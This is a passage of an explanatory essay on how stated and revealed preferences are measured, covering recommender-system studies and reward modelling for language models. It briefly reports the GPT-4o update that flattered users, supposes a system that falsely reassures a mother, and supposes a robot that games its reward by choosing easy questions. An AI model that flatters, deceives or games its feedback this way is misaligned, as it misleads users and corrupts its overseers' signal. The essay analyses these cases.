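These questions can have different answers for the same person at the same moment. Suppose a flatmate asks the woman scrolling at one in the morning what she wants to do. She could truthfully say that she longs to be asleep, that sleep would be better, or that she will probably scroll for another half hour. Only the last answer matches the behaviour her phone records. So when a report conflicts with behaviour, it may be about something other than motivational force, and the person need not be lying or confused about herself.

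### How people work out what to say

Lawlor thinks people often infer their desires from feelings and mental images. If so, their reports are only as reliable as those inferences. Lawlor distinguishes asking what someone wants from asking what to want. Katherine could decide that a second child would be a bad idea and still ask whether she wants one. To answer, she asks what is causing her to keep thinking about newborns, rather than what it would be reasonable to think about.

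Sydney Shoemaker suggested a quicker method, which is to ask "Shall I give you this?" Other things being equal, a rational person who wants the thing will say yes, and if she understands what wanting is, she will also say yes to "Do you want this?" Like the button that cleans the office, Shoemaker's question offers the thing without the work. It works well for a coffee, but Lawlor objects that Katherine wouldn't simply know her answer to "Shall I give you another child?" She would have to notice what the question made her imagine, and interpret that.

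Lawlor suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that desires cause vivid images because such images hold a person's attention and so make the desire more likely to be satisfied. If so, reports will tend to be biased towards desires for things that are easy to picture. The woman with a year's leave can picture sailing much more easily than having a degree, and this may affect her answer more than her actions.

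Behaviour can also influence the report. If Katherine never settles the question, Lawlor expects her to feel pressure to describe her desire in a way that fits her inaction, perhaps by saying that she wanted a child but not enough. The lazy worker may say that she can't want a clean office very much, because she never cleans it. An observer who treats either report as independent evidence of a weak desire counts the behaviour twice.

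Webber finds in Sartre an account on which people have direct access to their own desires, rather than having to infer them. But even with direct access to each of her desires, the worker might not be able to tell which is stronger.

### How wording selects a measure

A researcher can make a report less ambiguous by asking a more specific question. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people two questions about each of 52 news articles: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They then trained a separate recommendation system on the answers to each question.

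They then tested the systems on 6,488 new people. Each person reacted to 42 articles and received a recommendation from among ten others, based on a prediction of what she would actually want to read or of what she would ideally want to read, or picked at random. She could choose to read the recommended article or have a random one instead. Whatever she chose, she then had to read the recommended article and say what she thought of it. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have recommended different articles. Apart from the first row, these are average ratings on a seven-point scale:

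| | "Actually want" | "Ideally want" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Answers to the "actually" question better predicted what people would choose and what they would enjoy. So motivational force and felt pleasure agreed in this experiment, and both conflicted with people's judgement of what was good for them. The "ideal" system was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, while the "actual" system was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

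Khambatta and colleagues conclude that people would be better off if algorithms aimed at their ideals. That follows if we accept people's own judgment, just after reading, of whether they are better off. Someone who judges articles by how enjoyable they are could use the same results to argue for recommending the scandal. It is also unclear whether answers to the "ideally" question show what a person wants at all. She may be describing the reader she would like to be, which is closer to Lawlor's question of what to want.

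The 
way a question is asked may matter as well as its wording. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people compared their ordinary feed with one built from what they had said they wanted. Those who had described their wishes in an interview preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the ordinary one 29% of the time. Those who had used a structured manual method were almost evenly divided, at 33% and 28%. This suggests that people can say more about what they want when someone interviews them. But different people used the two methods, and a clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other don't by themselves prove that interviews work better.

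### Comparing reports with engagement

In research on social media, "stated preferences" are what people say they want, and "revealed preferences" are what their clicks and viewing suggest they want. Twitter's ranking algorithm promoted tweets it predicted people would engage with. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether the algorithm also gave people what they said they wanted.

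In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one when using Twitter. People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the other set. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier.

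Twitter's own randomised experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks their tweets. So the algorithm seems to have increased engagement while doing little to satisfy stated preferences, and to have satisfied them less well on politics. The effects are small, though, and the comparison with behaviour is indirect, because Milli and colleagues hid the tweets while collecting them and didn't record what each participant would have clicked on or lingered over. We also don't know why someone said no to a tweet that would have held her attention. She might have found it unpleasant, or enjoyed it and thought it bad for her.

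Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30) but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

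Epstein and colleagues also recorded what some participants did over the next day. Their likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies barely correlated with those values (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. That could explain the mismatch, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this causally, and the engagement data came from only 149 people. Still, it is a mistake to treat engagement as a single measure. Liking a post is partly a way of commenting on it, and following an account is a choice about what to see later, so both may be closer to reports than lingering on a video is.

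Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared the two measures in the same people. Young adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and engage with them instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they would like such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them significantly more. Only 20 people took part, and Kim and colleagues left out anyone whose answers and behaviour matched, so we can't infer from the study how common such gaps are. The instructions also encouraged people to act quickly in one task and think about an ideal in the other, which may account for much of the difference.

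*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for the woman with her phone. The study followed 21 people, mostly students, through 1,445 sessions of social media use in a week. Regret depended much less on how long a session lasted than on how far it exceeded what the person had intended. The coefficients were 0.36 for length and 0.76 for the excess, and when the analysis included both, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. So a ten-minute session may be more than someone wanted, even if an hour on another day is not. However, participants reported this excess themselves, and someone who regrets a session may be more inclined to say that she had meant to stop sooner.

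Companies that run video apps also get few answers to their questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes an app that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and gets a response less than 2% of the time. The people who do respond may be unusual. Suppose 900 of a video's 1,000 viewers are satisfied and 100 are not, but only 1% of the satisfied viewers answer, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied. The company receives 9 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones, and may conclude that most viewers disliked a video that 90% of them liked. It could correct for this if it knew how likely each kind of viewer was to answer, but it has to estimate that too.

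On that app, satisfied people also tended to show more signs of engagement than usual, and dissatisfied people fewer. But watch time alone can miss dissatisfaction completely. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), videos that users of the Chinese app Kuaishou reported as unwanted had the same distribution of watch time as other videos. People who reported a video on their second viewing watched it for longer that time than the first, perhaps to check that it was as bad as they thought. A learner given only the watch times might have inferred that they had come to like the video more.

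### Comparison ratings for language models

Developers of AI language models also rely on people's answers. In one common method, a rater reads a request and two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward function to many such comparisons, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. The usual rule linking scores to answers is the choice model used for the lazy worker, with β set to 1. If raters pick A three times out of four, A's score is higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.1.

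The two situations are different, even though the same formula is used for both. The worker who chooses coffee gets coffee, whereas a rater who chooses reply A gets another pair of replies to compare. Her click is a choice, and if the law of desire is true, she most wanted to make it. But she may have wanted to make it in order to do her job properly, or to finish by five. As evidence about the replies themselves, her click is closer to a report that she judges A better by whatever standard she is using.

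That standard may not be her own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to write and compare replies, with written instructions on how to judge them. A contractor following them can prefer a reply about tax law without wanting to know anything about tax. Her answer is reasonable evidence of which reply better meets the instructions, if she can tell, but it is weak evidence of what she wants and even weaker evidence of how strongly she wants it.

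Combining different people's answers makes the scores harder to interpret. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short replies and 40% always prefer long ones. Although each rater's preference is fixed, the formula gives short replies a lead of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4, just as if everyone had a slight and wavering preference for them.

Ratings from a model's actual users, such as a thumbs-up after a reply, come closer to measuring what those people want, but they mostly record an immediate reaction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI later said it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People may well have liked the flattering replies when they rated them, but we can't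 tell from a thumbs-up whether they wanted a model that flatters them.

### Why combining the signals takes a value judgement

Behaviour and reports can each mislead, so it is natural to use both. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026), a paper on recommending short videos, describes recent industry work that treats behaviour as a noisy measure of an underlying preference. If several signals share a cause, combining them should give a better estimate of it than any one alone. This is sensible when the noise comes from something like the length of a video, which affects how long people watch whether or not they like it.

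It is less sensible when the signals measure different things. Take an invented case in which the lazy worker's choices put coffee 2.2 units ahead in force, as they did when we ignored the cost of effort. We then ask her how pleased she would be to get each thing, from 0 to 10, and she says 9 for a clean office and 3 for coffee. The clean office is 6 points ahead in feeling. Let *w* be the weight we give to force, so that feeling gets 1 − *w*, and let *c* be the number of units of force that one rating point is worth. Then

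overall lead of coffee = 2.2*w* − 6*c*(1 − *w*)

and coffee comes out ahead if *w* is greater than 6*c* ÷ (2.2 + 6*c*).

| Worth of one rating point | Weight on force above which coffee wins | Result with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of force | 73% | Clean office ahead by 1.9 |
| 0.2 units of force | 35% | Coffee ahead by 0.5 |

Giving the two signals equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until the designer decides what a rating point is worth, and the worker's choices and answers don't determine that. Even the 2.2 depends on the value assumed for β. If β were 2 instead of 1, the two thresholds would rise to 85% and 52%.

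To learn *w* and *c* from data, the designer has to choose what they should predict, such as whether the worker still uses her robot after a month or whether she regrets its errands. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can keep users coming back. But a company that sets its weights by whether users come back is still measuring what people want by what they do, only over a longer period.

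Choosing the weights is a value judgement because it means deciding which of the worker's desires should count for more when they conflict. Two designers who agree on every fact about her could still choose different weights and so send the robot on different errands.

### What a learner should aim at

Some people would avoid the problem by inferring wants from choices alone. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over statements because people may not act on what they say. Relying on choices also means the system doesn't have to judge which wants are worthy. This works well for someone picking a route home, but badly for the woman who can't stop watching videos, because the system would learn to make them harder to stop watching.

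Aiming at felt satisfaction would deal with her case, and it fits Heathwood's view that only what genuinely attracts a person benefits her. But people want many things besides feeling satisfied. A mother who asks an AI system to check that her son got home safely wants him to be safe. A false reassurance would please her as much as a true one, at least until she found out, so aiming only at her satisfaction would give the system no reason to tell her the truth. The system would also learn little from someone with severe anhedonia, who may need help more than most.

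A third possible target is what people would want after careful reflection. Kim and colleagues treat stated preferences as a proxy for this, and connect it with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between what a person would desire if she were rational and informed, what is best for her, and what is morally right. These can differ, since a well-informed person may want to give away more than is good for her. Reflection can also go wrong. If a system had asked Emily what she wanted, she would have told it to keep her working on her PhD, because she thought she ought to finish it even as she grew more and more miserable.

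When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what people said they wanted to see, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It had about as much hostility towards the other side as before. Perhaps people want that hostility even on reflection, or perhaps answering a question about each of 20 tweets doesn't involve much reflection.

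All three proposals assume a single ranking of preferences for a system to learn and satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value and why, and that some values can't be compared on one scale. They think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those standards.

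This is attractive when someone has no strongest desire, as may be true of the woman with a year's leave. A good careers adviser would help her think about both her longing for the sea and her ten years of work, and leave the decision to her, rather than assign weights to them and announce the result. But even with standards for a role, it can still be necessary to find out what people want. A waiter whose role is to bring customers what they ask for still has to find out what that is. People will also disagree about the standards, including over the old question of whether to follow a person's choices, feelings or judgement.

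A fairly good practical answer for the lazy worker is to have the robot tell her that she usually goes for coffee but says she would be happier with a clean office, and ask which errand she wants today. Her reply is a decision, so nobody has to convert rating points into units of force. Giving her decisions authority over her habits and feelings is a value judgement, but few people would object to it for her own errands. A social media feed can't work this way, because it involves hundreds of choices a day and nobody wants to make them all. Its designers could let people set and revise general rules, but would still have to decide how much weight to give clicks that conflict with those rules.

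### When asking changes the want

Even a careful question may change what the researcher is trying to measure. If Baker is right that judging one desire to be stronger can help make it stronger, a survey may create some of the preferences it records. Charles Taylor, whom Lawlor discusses, similarly thinks that how we interpret our emotions and the desires bound up with them partly makes them what they are. He adds that we can't change our emotions at will just by renaming them.

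Lawlor describes a more ordinary way this can happen. Before Katherine has settled whether she wants another child, she may try out the idea that she does, and keep the old baby clothes instead of giving them away. If someone asked her every week, she might try out the idea more often, and it would be hard to say how much of her eventual desire had been there at the start.

Some evidence suggests that a brief interruption can change what people do. Ahmed and colleagues mention a field experiment with 280 people who used One Sec, an app that made them wait a moment when they tried to open certain other apps and let them cancel. Over six weeks, this reduced how often they actually opened those apps by 57%. The wait may have weakened their desire to look, or it may have given a stronger desire time to take effect. The wait also made opening the apps slightly more trouble, so the result doesn't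 show what a question alone would have done.

A researcher could test whether asking people what they want changes what they do by asking a random half of a group and then comparing how both halves behave. If the halves behaved differently, asking had an effect, but she still wouldn't know which half's behaviour was the better guide to what they wanted. Someone who has thought about the question may see her desires more clearly, or she may have talked herself into a new one.

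The effect is more worrying if the system that asks the questions is also rewarded for satisfying the answers. Suppose the worker's robot fetches coffee easily but cleans badly. If it asks "Would you like a coffee?" at three every afternoon, she will often say yes, and it will score well. If it asked what she would like, she might say a clean office. Its designer could fix the wording in advance so that the robot can't learn which question gets the easier answer.
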